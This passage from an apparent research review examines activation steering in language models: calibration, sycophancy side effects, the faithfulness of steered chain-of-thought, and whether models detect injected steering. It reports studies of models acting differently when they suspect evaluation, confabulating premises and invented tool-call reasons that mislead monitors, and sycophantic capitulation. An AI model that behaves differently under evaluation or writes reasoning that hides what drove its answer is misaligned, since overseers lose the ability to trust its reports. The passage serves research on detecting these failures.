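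Changing every answer's confidence by the same amount can't fix a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Miao and Ungar therefore chose a separate steering strength for each question. They used a probe, a small model trained on the activations, to estimate the chance of a correct answer, and steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. The model solved the problem in a separate, unsteered run. On maths questions, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B.

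Most of the information in this method comes from the probe. A developer who needs only a calibrated number could use the probe's estimate directly. Steering is useful if the model has to state that number to a user.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, used a probe without changing the activations. For each option in a multiple-choice question, CORAL estimates how far the model's probability is from the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. It then adjusts the probabilities by these estimates and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if a model gives an option a probability of 0.5 and the probe estimates that this is 0.2 too low, the option moves to 0.7 before rescaling.

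On MMLU, CORAL reduced Mistral-7B's ECE from 18.5 to 3.3 percentage points and raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2%. Training CORAL's probe required 8,400 questions with known answers. The researchers call this steering, but it only corrects the model's output, so it isn't an activation intervention in the sense used here. The result is further evidence that activations contain information about correctness that a model's ordinary probabilities leave out.

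### Is calibration a side effect of other steering?

If small, targeted changes can improve calibration this much, a vector meant for something else could plausibly damage it. But few studies have tested this directly. Broad studies of side effects mostly score what a model writes, and benchmark checks mostly score whether its answers are right. Measuring calibration requires comparing the model's confidence in its answers with how often they are right.

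The closest evidence comes from the CORAL paper, in which Miao and colleagues compared their own method with Inference-Time Intervention, an existing method that steers the outputs of attention heads towards truthfulness. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 61.4% with and without Inference-Time Intervention, but its ECE rose from 3.2 to 12.0 percentage points with it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy stayed at 61.9% while ECE rose from 8.6 to 26.0 percentage points.

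Steering didn't always make calibration worse. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.4%, but ECE improved from 32.9 to 12.2. On RACE, the Brier score improved even though ECE got worse. These results fit the idea that accuracy and calibration can change independently, and that a single measure of calibration isn't enough.

In Miao and colleagues' results, however, the ratio of steered to unsteered ECE is the same for all three models to three significant figures (3.03 on ARC-Challenge and 0.370 on HellaSwag). Separate measurements of three models would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so we shouldn't count them as three independent results. Truthfulness is also closely related to confidence, so steering it is a weak test of how steering an unrelated trait affects calibration. The comparison is a good reason to run that test, but we shouldn't use it to estimate how often steering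 harms calibration or by how much.

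## Does steering against sycophancy also suppress justified agreement?

Researchers often steer models against sycophancy, which can make them less willing to agree with users who are right. In the most direct test so far, a steering vector nearly stopped one model from endorsing whatever opinion a user stated, but it also reduced the model's agreement with plainly true statements by about a seventh. Other researchers report directions that reduce sycophancy more selectively, but most of their tests were unlikely to reveal this side effect.

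### Why false claims alone aren't enough

A common way to measure sycophancy is to count how often a model agrees with users' false claims. This count can't distinguish a model that defers less from one that disagrees more whether or not the user is right. Suppose a model agrees with 60 of 100 false claims and 95 of 100 true ones, and steering lowers these figures to 20 and 55. Measured on the false claims alone, sycophancy has fallen by two-thirds. But the gap between true and false claims is still 35 points, so a claim's truth affects the model's answer no more than it did before.

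This concern goes back to early work on the method. In 2023, the blog post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* described a vector computed from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to questions of opinion. Subtracting it from Llama-2-7B's activations improved the model's TruthfulQA score. A commenter asked whether it also made the model contrarian, and suggested asking the model about the size of government once as a conservative and once as a liberal. Both users should get the same answer if steering removes deference, but each should get the other side's view if it makes the model contrarian. The TruthfulQA score can't distinguish these outcomes, because a contrarian model could also do well on questions about popular misconceptions.

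Steering a model against sycophancy sometimes makes it reluctant to affirm uncontroversial truths. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gives examples of this. When asked about an elementary mathematical truth, the steered model began its answer with "No" and then wrote that it was unable to disagree.

### Opposite stances on 25 topics

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) measured this directly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The user asserted opposite positions on the same topic in separate conversations, such as that the Earth is flat and that it is round, or that cats are better pets than dogs and the reverse. Of the 25 topics, six were matters of taste, seven were opinions on which training might have given the model a preference, six were common misconceptions and six were well-established facts. Buchan prompted the model to respond as a friend in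 a casual conversation and to begin with YES or NO, and collected 20 responses to each of the 50 statements.

The steering vector was the model's average layer-8 activation when it disagreed minus its average when it agreed. Buchan considered three hypotheses about what such a vector captures. If it captures deference to the user, steering should reduce only sycophantic agreement. If it captures a general preference for NO over YES, steering should reduce agreement with true statements just as much. If it captures agreement in general, but some kinds of agreement are easier to shift than others, steering should reduce both sycophantic agreement and agreement with true statements, but by different amounts.

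The results fit the last hypothesis. Seven topics counted as sycophantic because the unsteered model agreed with both stances more than 60% of the time. On these, steering cut agreement by 89%, from 93% to about 10%. Agreement with established facts fell by 14%, from 96% to about 82%. That 96% matches the average for five of the six factual topics, excluding the one on whether humans lived alongside dinosaurs, where the unsteered model affirmed the truth only 55% of the time. Across all six, agreement with the facts fell by 20%.

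Testing only the false versions of these facts would not have revealed the problem. The unsteered model agreed with them less than 6% of the time, so steering had almost no agreement to reduce. On a subset of items, the effects on the two kinds of agreement differed by 75 percentage points with the real vector and only about 7 with a random direction.

It is also debatable whether steering fixed the sycophancy. A model with stable tastes would agree either that cats are better pets or that dogs are, but the steered model mostly rejected both statements. We can't tell from the YES and NO counts whether it now declines to take sides or still bases its answer on the user's opinion, but now disagrees instead of agreeing.

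Testing both stances also corrects mistakes about the unsteered model. It agreed only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so its 90% agreement with the reverse is not good evidence of sycophancy. Buchan used the lower of the two agreement rates as a measure of sycophancy for each topic. This measure predicted how much steering would change the answers, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. In the one clear exception, the model usually agreed both that zoos are unethical and that they are ethical, so the measure predicted an effect of 72%, but the actual effect was 24%.

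The size of the side effect also depended on the prompt. Buchan repeated part of the test at half the steering strength with a neutral prompt. Under this prompt, the unsteered model agreed with only 5% of statements on the sycophantic topics, and steering reduced agreement with established facts from 100% to 70%. Agreement with facts fell only to 97% under the friendly prompt, and to 93% under one that asked for an expert's honest assessment. Each figure comes from about 30 responses on three topics. But if the pattern holds, a test that uses only a friendly prompt could greatly understate the harm to ordinary factual conversations.

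The evidence comes from one model, with weights compressed to 4 bits, and a small set of topics. Buchan also tried Mistral-7B, but steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful comparison with factual agreement.

### Why might a vector affect both kinds of agreement?

Sycophantic and factual agreement can produce different activations even if a steering vector affects both. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers. The first is high when the model is about to agree, the second when the user has stated a preference, and the third when the user's claim is true. Sycophantic agreement is then (2, 1, 0), factual agreement is (2, 0, 1), and disagreement is (0, 0, 0). With equal numbers of both kinds of agreement, their average is (2, 0.5, 0.5), and the vector from there to disagreement is (−2, −0.5, −0.5).

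Subtracting the third number from the second gives 1 for sycophantic agreement and −1 for factual agreement, so the two can be distinguished from the activations. But the vector lowers the second and third numbers equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. It also lowers the first number by 2 in both cases. A selective vector would have to come from a contrast between sycophantic and factual agreement, which here gives (0, 1, −1).

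Buchan found something similar in the real model. The main directions of variation for sycophantic and factual agreement overlapped less than those for random halves of the same data (0.15 versus 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the two sets of directions captured nearly equal shares of the steering vector (31% and 33%).

The claim that the model represents two kinds of agreement is weaker than these figures suggest. The sycophantic topics were mostly things like pets and drinks, while the factual ones were more like evolution and vaccines. Even if the model represented only one kind of agreement, activations for such different subjects would probably overlap less than those from a random split. A better comparison would use the same questions for both kinds.

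The geometry also does not explain the main result, because the vector overlaps equally with both kinds of agreement but reduced one far more than the other. Buchan suggests that the two kinds of agreement respond differently as the model generates its answer, or that a few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) encode the distinction and the residual stream dilutes it.

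### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used the same questions to study both kinds of agreement. They labelled the model's agreement sycophantic if the user had claimed, for example, that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine if the user had claimed that it is 6. They then computed separate vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise of the user. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement vectors were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but nearly perpendicular by layer 25, where the cosine was 0.07. The praise vector was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

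This could partly explain Buchan's result, since the two kinds of agreement may not yet be separate at layer 8. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Buchan's vector also reduced factual agreement at layer 16, halfway through the model.

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured selectivity by dividing the change in the steered behaviour by the largest change in the other two, counting any smaller change as one percentage point:

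selectivity = change in steered behaviour / max(1 point, largest other change)

They called a layer selective if the steered behaviour changed by at least 3 points and this ratio was at least 3. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in it | Largest other change | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
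| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

These results don't contradict Buchan's as much as they seem to. Buchan's vector lowered sycophantic agreement by about 83 points and factual agreement by about 14, a ratio of about 6, so it would count as selective by this standard. A vector can meet this standard and still make a model deny true statements.

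The model's initial agreement rates also made it easy for steering to look selective between the two kinds of agreement. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly, so it initially agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. They then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single vector for agreement in general could have produced the same pattern. Adding it would raise agreement only with false claims, because agreement with true claims was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would mainly lower agreement with true claims, since the model already agreed with almost no false ones. The near-zero cosine in later layers is better evidence for two directions, as is the fact that steering still worked after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours.

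A harder test with TruthfulQA questions avoided this problem. The unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of responses and with true ones in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered the first rate by 4.5 percentage points (9% of its starting value) and the second by 0.2 points (3%). This is some evidence that the steering was selective, but its effect was small.

The results for praise matter because, if praise and agreement are separate, a developer could stop a model from endorsing false claims without reducing its flattery.

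### Resisting pushback

Sycophancy also occurs when a model abandons a right answer after the user objects. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They asked the models TruthfulQA questions, replied that the answer didn't seem right, and recorded the second answer. Linear probes could predict a change of answer from activations in several parts of the models, but steering worked best on a small set of attention heads in the middle layers.

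Genadi and colleagues counted only switches from right to wrong. Steering could also have made the models keep wrong answers when users correctly objected. To check this, we can use the published accuracies before and after the objection to calculate how many wrong answers the models corrected. The last row of the table gives the result, assuming that all the figures come from the same questions.

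| | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, steered | Llama, unsteered | Llama, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before objection | 52.4% | 54.8% | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Accuracy after objection | 42.6% | 53.6% | 37.2% | 49.3% |
| Right answers that became wrong | 40.7% | 34.4% | 51.7% | 25.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 24% | 39% | 25% | 22% |

Steering doesn't seem to have made either model much more resistant to correction. Gemma corrected more of its wrong answers than before, and Llama only slightly fewer. This is the most encouraging evidence that an intervention can reduce sycophancy without suppressing justified agreement, and it fits Buchan's suggestion that attention heads carry the distinction between the two. But steering along a random direction in the same kind of component also lowered Llama's rate of bad switches, from 51.7% to 42.7%, so about a third of the improvement may be a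 general effect of disturbing the model.

Smaller models may not have a usable direction for capitulation. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for one in the residual streams of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In an early sample, a difference-of-means direction ranked a response that gave in above one that held firm 81% of the time. On questions not used to compute the direction, it did so only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers who don't test a direction on new questions could mistake noise for a sycophancy vector.

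### Steering towards a sceptic

Steering vectors made for other purposes can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared existing vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate with a standard difference-of-means vector for sycophancy. The role vectors resemble persona vectors but represent a role instead of a trait. The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user first stated an opinion, and the main measure was the log-probability of the answer that matched the user's opinion minus that of the other answer.

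On average, the role vectors reduced this log-probability measure 68% as much as the standard vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Their effect on the share of sycophantic answers was about 103% of the standard vector's in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. In Qwen, the Judge vector lowered the log-probability measure nearly as much as the standard vector did, but it reduced the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 points, compared with 20.9 for the standard vector. Random vectors of equal length also had a sizeable average effect on Qwen's log-probabilities, so part of the reduction there may not be specific to any role.

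The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the standard one, with cosine similarities below 0.17. As with the Big Five vectors, that doesn't rule out shared effects, such as making the model disagree more in general.

To check for over-correction, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. The unsteered model stated the correct fact in all 16 responses, and so did the model steered with the Skeptic, Judge or standard vector, so the test showed no advantage for the role vectors. An earlier keyword-based count had given the standard vector only 9 out of 16, partly because it misclassified a response that explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

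A perfect score on eight true claims is weak evidence. If steering made a model reject 14% of true claims, it would still accept all eight about 30% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. The grading was also more lenient than Buchan's. An AI reviewer credited any response that contained the correct fact, even if the model opened by disagreeing with the user, which Buchan would have counted as a NO.

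Some newer methods select finer-grained features. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They rewrote responses to be progressively more or less sycophantic and kept the features whose activation rose steadily across the rewrites. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with these features reduced sycophancy more than the baselines did. But their sycophancy score counts how often a response validates the user, is indirect or accepts the user's framing. Since all validation counts as sycophancy, a model that withheld deserved support would score better.

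### Sycophancy features and evaluation awareness

Steering sycophancy may also affect how a model responds to signs that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this by instructing GPT-OSS-20b to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only if it suspected an evaluation. Half of the 100 programming prompts imitated the dense, citation-heavy style of AI researchers, and half imitated ordinary users. Evaluation awareness here means only how closely the model's use of type hints matched the researcher-style prompts, and doesn't imply consciousness.

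Adding sycophancy-related features raised the score about as much as adding features related to scheming (deliberately hiding goals from overseers). Baek and colleagues conclude that their methods can't separate sycophancy from scheming as reasons why models behave differently under evaluation.

The result is weaker evidence about ordinary sycophancy. The researchers found the "sycophancy" features using sentences about raters, observers and scoring criteria, so it isn't surprising that these features made the model more responsive to signs of evaluation. The F1 score combines the share of researcher-style prompts the model flags by adding type hints with the share of its flags that are correct. In the usual calculation, a model that adds type hints to everything scores 0.67 on a balanced set, so steering could raise a low score just by making type hints more common.

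A separate experiment gives the link some support. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers significantly increased evaluation awareness in three of four models, though not clearly in GPT-OSS-20b itself (p = 0.089). All of these experiments made models more sycophantic, and none tested whether steering against sycophancy lowers evaluation awareness. If it did, a steered model's results on safety tests could change even if its behaviour in ordinary use did not.

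### What should a test of sycophancy measure?

A sound test reports a separate rate for each situation in the table and compares it with the unsteered model's rate.

| What the user does | Sign of sycophancy | Sign of over-correction |
|---|---|---|
| States a false claim | Agrees | – |
| States a true claim | – | Disagrees or won't confirm it |
| Takes either side on a matter of taste | Agrees with both | Rejects both |
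| Objects to a right answer | Switches or withdraws it | – |
| Objects to a wrong answer | – | Repeats it |

The test also needs the same factual questions with no claim from the user, as in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). If accuracy falls on these questions too, steering has damaged the model's factual answers in general, not just its willingness to agree. Limiting the test to questions the unsteered model can answer helps separate deference from ignorance. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this by keeping only questions the model answers correctly in both orders of the options.

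Evaluations should sort responses into more categories than agreement and disagreement. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) also tracks changes from a correct answer to "Uncertain", which shows whether an intervention has replaced false agreement with evasion. For open-ended conversations, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user claim by its validity, stakes and how open the question is, so that the grader doesn't penalise appropriate agreement.

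Another problem with multiple-choice tests is that steering may change how often a model chooses the word "Agree" or the first option. To check for this, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) repeats its steering tests with the options in reverse order and with random directions of equal size.

Single-turn results may understate the problem. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, all three models gave in more often over several rounds than in one. The wording of an objection also matters. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Qwen2.5-1.5B switched from a right answer to a wrong one 50% of the time when asked "Are you sure?" and 38% of the time after an emotional appeal. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 38% and 52%. Searching responses for the correct answer undercounted these failures by 18 to 24 percentage points, because a model often mentions the right answer while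 abandoning it.

Finally, the test needs enough true claims. By a standard calculation for two independent samples, it needs about 80 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 96% to 82%. Buchan's main test used six, each repeated 20 times, and repeating the same claims can't show whether the effect extends to other facts.

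## Does a steered model's written reasoning still explain its answer?

A steered model's written reasoning often doesn't explain its answer. When researchers steer a model towards a wrong answer, it may invent a fact to justify that answer, or reason correctly and then give the wrong answer anyway. Models seldom mention that anything unusual is affecting them, and most can't reliably detect the steering even when asked. These findings come from steering the answer itself. There is much less evidence on whether a vector for tone or persona has a similar effect.

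### Why the final answer says little

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Developers read it to learn why a model acted as it did, so they lose useful information if an intervention makes it less faithful, even if every answer stays the same.

Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's written reasoning led to its answer. Suppose a maths question comes with a note that the answer is 42. A model could copy the 42 and write a derivation that ends there. If 42 is right, the benchmark gives full marks, even though the derivation had no influence on the answer. A wrong answer can also come with faithful reasoning, for example when a model makes an arithmetic slip in its derivation and carries it through to the final total.

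Researchers test the faithfulness of written reasoning by changing something and observing the effect. They can delete the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or add a cue to the prompt to see whether a model that follows the cue also mentions it. Steering lets them change the model's answer through its activations and see what reasoning it writes.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

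Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters yes-or-no questions covering anachronisms, logic puzzles, social norms and sport. For each model, they computed a direction as the difference between its mean activations on questions it went on to answer "yes" and on those it went on to answer "no", measured at the last token before its reasoning began.

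The resulting direction predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers take the lower scores on logic puzzles as a sign that the models worked out those answers during the reasoning.

The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. For the last two columns, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers per task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer.

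| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4%, 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logic puzzles | 65.4%, 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social norms | 89.8%, 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8%, 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

The model hardly needed its reasoning for the anachronism questions, but it usually followed misleading reasoning when the researchers supplied it. The probe predicted the answers to the sport questions almost perfectly, yet about half of them changed when the reasoning was removed. An answer that can be predicted in advance can therefore still change. Across all five models, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

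Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding or subtracting it at every token after the prompt. This often flipped correct answers, and in every combination it did so more often than random perpendicular directions of equal length. The random directions also had a considerable effect, levelling off at around 50% of answers flipped, as we would expect if strong steering reduced the model to guessing between two options. The gap was widest in the two largest models because random directions disturbed them less.

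The main test used only questions that the model had initially answered correctly, while the controls used a random sample. Wrong answers tend to be less stable, so this difference probably made the controls look more disruptive and the comparison stricter.

The method worked poorly on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model trained to deliberate at length before it answers. The probe was less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and even there, as on the other tasks, steering flipped a negligible number of answers compared with the control. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text itself. With only one such model, it is hard to tell whether this explains the result or the steering method was at fault.

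### False premises and conclusions that don't follow

When steering produced a wrong answer, an LLM judge assessed whether the written reasoning contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. These two questions give four categories. Cox and colleagues use "hallucination" for cases where the reasoning contains a false premise and the answer doesn't follow from it, but "incoherence" avoids confusion with invented facts in general.

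| | Answer follows | Answer doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Incoherence |

Without steering, one model gave a true premise and correctly answered "no" when asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. When steered towards "yes", it gave the premise that Messi is a basketball player and answered that the sentence was plausible. This is confabulation, because the false premise would support the answer if it were true.

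In an example of non-entailment, a puzzle said that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. The steered Gemma 2 2B repeated this, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. A reader can catch such a contradiction from the text alone, but has to know who Messi is to catch the confabulation.

In the paper, the judge classified 200 responses twice. In the first round, it labelled 108 as incoherent, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and five as sound. Those last five must have been mislabelled, since true premises and valid logic can't lead to a wrong answer. The judge gave the same label both times in 81.5% of cases.

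More than half of these responses were incoherent, and incoherence became more common as steering grew stronger. Some responses simply degenerated, such as one that repeated the made-up word "choyevness". The 87 cases of confabulation and non-entailment are more worrying because the text can look normal.

Some of the labels are debatable. One response defended "telling on people" as whistleblowing, and the judge counted this as a false premise because whistleblowing concerns serious wrongdoing. The response's claim is closer to a disputed moral judgement than an invented fact. The judge was also told that every answer was wrong, which may have made it more likely to find faults.

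Most importantly, the researchers classified only errors caused by steering. Unsteered models also make errors, and some of those surely come with false premises. Without classifying those errors in the same way, we can't tell how much steering increases the rate of confabulation.

### Invented reasons for tool calls

Other reasoning models have proved easier to steer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. On the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the model wrote its first word of reasoning.

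The researchers then added or subtracted a difference-of-means vector for calling a tool, and report that this flipped 7–79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the highest strengths, the rates ranged from 11%, for suppressing GLM-Z1-9B's calls on When2Call, to 79%, for inducing calls in the same model on BFCL. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-call vector.

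Reasoning before answering did not make Qwen3-4B harder to steer. On When2Call, the strongest steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases when the model reasoned first and 29% when it didn't. The vector acts throughout generation, so a longer response gives it more tokens to affect.

Two LLM judges compared each steered response with the unsteered one and chose one of six descriptions of the change. Among the When2Call cases where steering induced a tool call in Qwen3-4B, the judges chose the same description in 58. In 53 of these, they judged that the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call.

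The table adds up the flipped cases on which both judges agreed, across both models and both benchmarks.

| Main change in the reasoning | Tool call induced | Tool call suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented support | 108 | 4 |
| Noted an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Much more hedging and re-evaluation | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argued fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |
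| Total | 161 | 88 |

Invented support was thus common only when steering induced a tool call. The tasks probably explain much of this, because a model has to make up any missing required information to call a tool but needs only a reason for doubt to decline.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music. The steered model noted the mismatch in its reasoning, then concluded that it should set the volume to 100. In another example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The unsteered model searched for one, while the steered model went over whether it needed the state and then asked for more details. Someone who read only the steered model's response to the salon request might think the model was being careful.

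The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, so they may have expected to find rationalisation. The table also leaves out every case on which they disagreed. But the difference between the two columns is too large to be explained by a few doubtful labels.

### Longer reasoning isn't necessarily better reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues also measured the length of the reasoning at the highest steering strengths. They divided cases by model, benchmark, steering direction and whether the decision flipped, which gave 16 groups. The average length rose in 13 of them and more than doubled in some.

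The added length isn't a dependable sign that the model was counteracting the vector or justifying the new decision. Steering Qwen3-4B away from tool calls on When2Call increased its reasoning to 2.3 times the usual length when the decision held, but only 1.4 times when it flipped. Steering the same model toward calls hardly changed the length when the decision held. A monitor that flagged unusually long reasoning would therefore miss some flips and raise false alarms about decisions that steering had not changed.

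Steering can also directly add the visible signs of careful thought. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) computed vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples in three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Adding a vector made the corresponding behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. If a model backtracks because of a vector, the backtracking is no longer good evidence that the model has found a mistake.

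*ChainSearch* (2026) tested whether steering that changes a model's written reasoning also improves its answers, using 512 test problems from a synthetic arithmetic task. Steering along directions associated with correct reasoning changed how long the reasoning was and how often the model backtracked, but did not consistently improve the answers. Steering at more points changed more outcomes, mostly for the worse.

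### Is the steered reasoning really unfaithful?

A steered model arguably shouldn't be faulted for leaving the steering out of its written reasoning. Faithfulness tests usually check whether a model discloses something in its prompt, but a steering vector isn't in the text. We can't expect a model to report a disturbance it doesn't detect.

The reasoning might still be a faithful account of how the steered model reached its answer, even though its premise is false. Perhaps steering first led the model to write that Messi plays basketball, and the model then relied on that sentence to answer.

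Non-entailment, where the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives the other, is stronger evidence that the reasoning doesn't explain the answer. But Cox and colleagues steered every generated token, including those of the final answer, and they acknowledge that the vector may have pushed the answer token directly. In that case, the reasoning could have accurately described the model's computation until steering overrode it at the final answer.

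Two further experiments would help separate these possibilities. One would stop steering just before the final answer, and the other would give the steered reasoning to an unsteered model. If the unsteered model also says that the Messi sentence is plausible, the false premise is enough to produce the answer. If it corrects the mistake, the steered answer probably depended on the vector's continuing influence. Substituted reasoning strongly affected answers to anachronism questions, which suggests that the written reasoning will often matter.

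The reasoning misleads the reader in both cases. Someone who sees the claim about Messi would conclude that the model lacks a basic fact about sport, and might try to supply it. In the "Baby Shark" case, they might rewrite the description of the volume tool. Neither change would address the cause, which is the steering vector. The developer who added the vector can take its effect into account, but a user or an automated monitor that sees only the text cannot.

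So the harm is real for anyone who relies on written reasoning to oversee a model, even if "unfaithful" is too harsh a word. It is less clear that steering causes the problem, because the tests on unsteered models suggest that they also write reasoning that their answers don't depend on. On questions like these, steering may mainly expose an existing weakness by giving the model something false to justify.

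### Can models tell that they are being steered?

If models can detect steering, it is harder to excuse written reasoning that leaves it out. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added vectors for concepts such as "bread". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection.

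The models often reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so they couldn't have inferred the injection from their own text. But their reports depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, a question that ordinary tasks don't include, just two of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to invented reasons. Lindsey forced a model to say an out-of-place word, and when asked about it, the model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey had injected the word's concept beforehand, the model more often accepted the word as intentional, and in the examples shown it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind.

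Later studies reproduced the basic result in open-weight models, but their interpretations differ. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) also reports a 20% success rate, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but performance collapsed on closely related tasks such as multiple-choice identification. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and that they tend to guess common, concrete concepts.

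Injection may simply make a model say "yes" to everything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the shift towards "yes" was just as large on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey ran a similar check and found no such shift. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also argues against this explanation for Gemma 3 27B, tracing detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress a default "no". The ability to detect injections was missing from the base models tested, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

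Even when a model does detect an intervention, it may not be detecting steering specifically. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept but its activations were unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from steering. The models may be sensitive to any irregularity, which would help flag an intervention but not explain an answer.

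Training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), the best model detected 95.5% of injected steering vectors after fine-tuning, with no false alarms on clean inputs. But the trained models were easier to steer than the originals on both factual and safety benchmarks.

Steered models occasionally interrupt and correct their own answers without being prompted to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models practical questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. In 3.8% of responses, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models, and no model restarted in 7,892 responses without steering.

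Much of this probably comes from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. A plausible but false premise is much harder to recognise as a mistake than an essay on body positions in reply to a question about probability.

### Steering a model to disclose more

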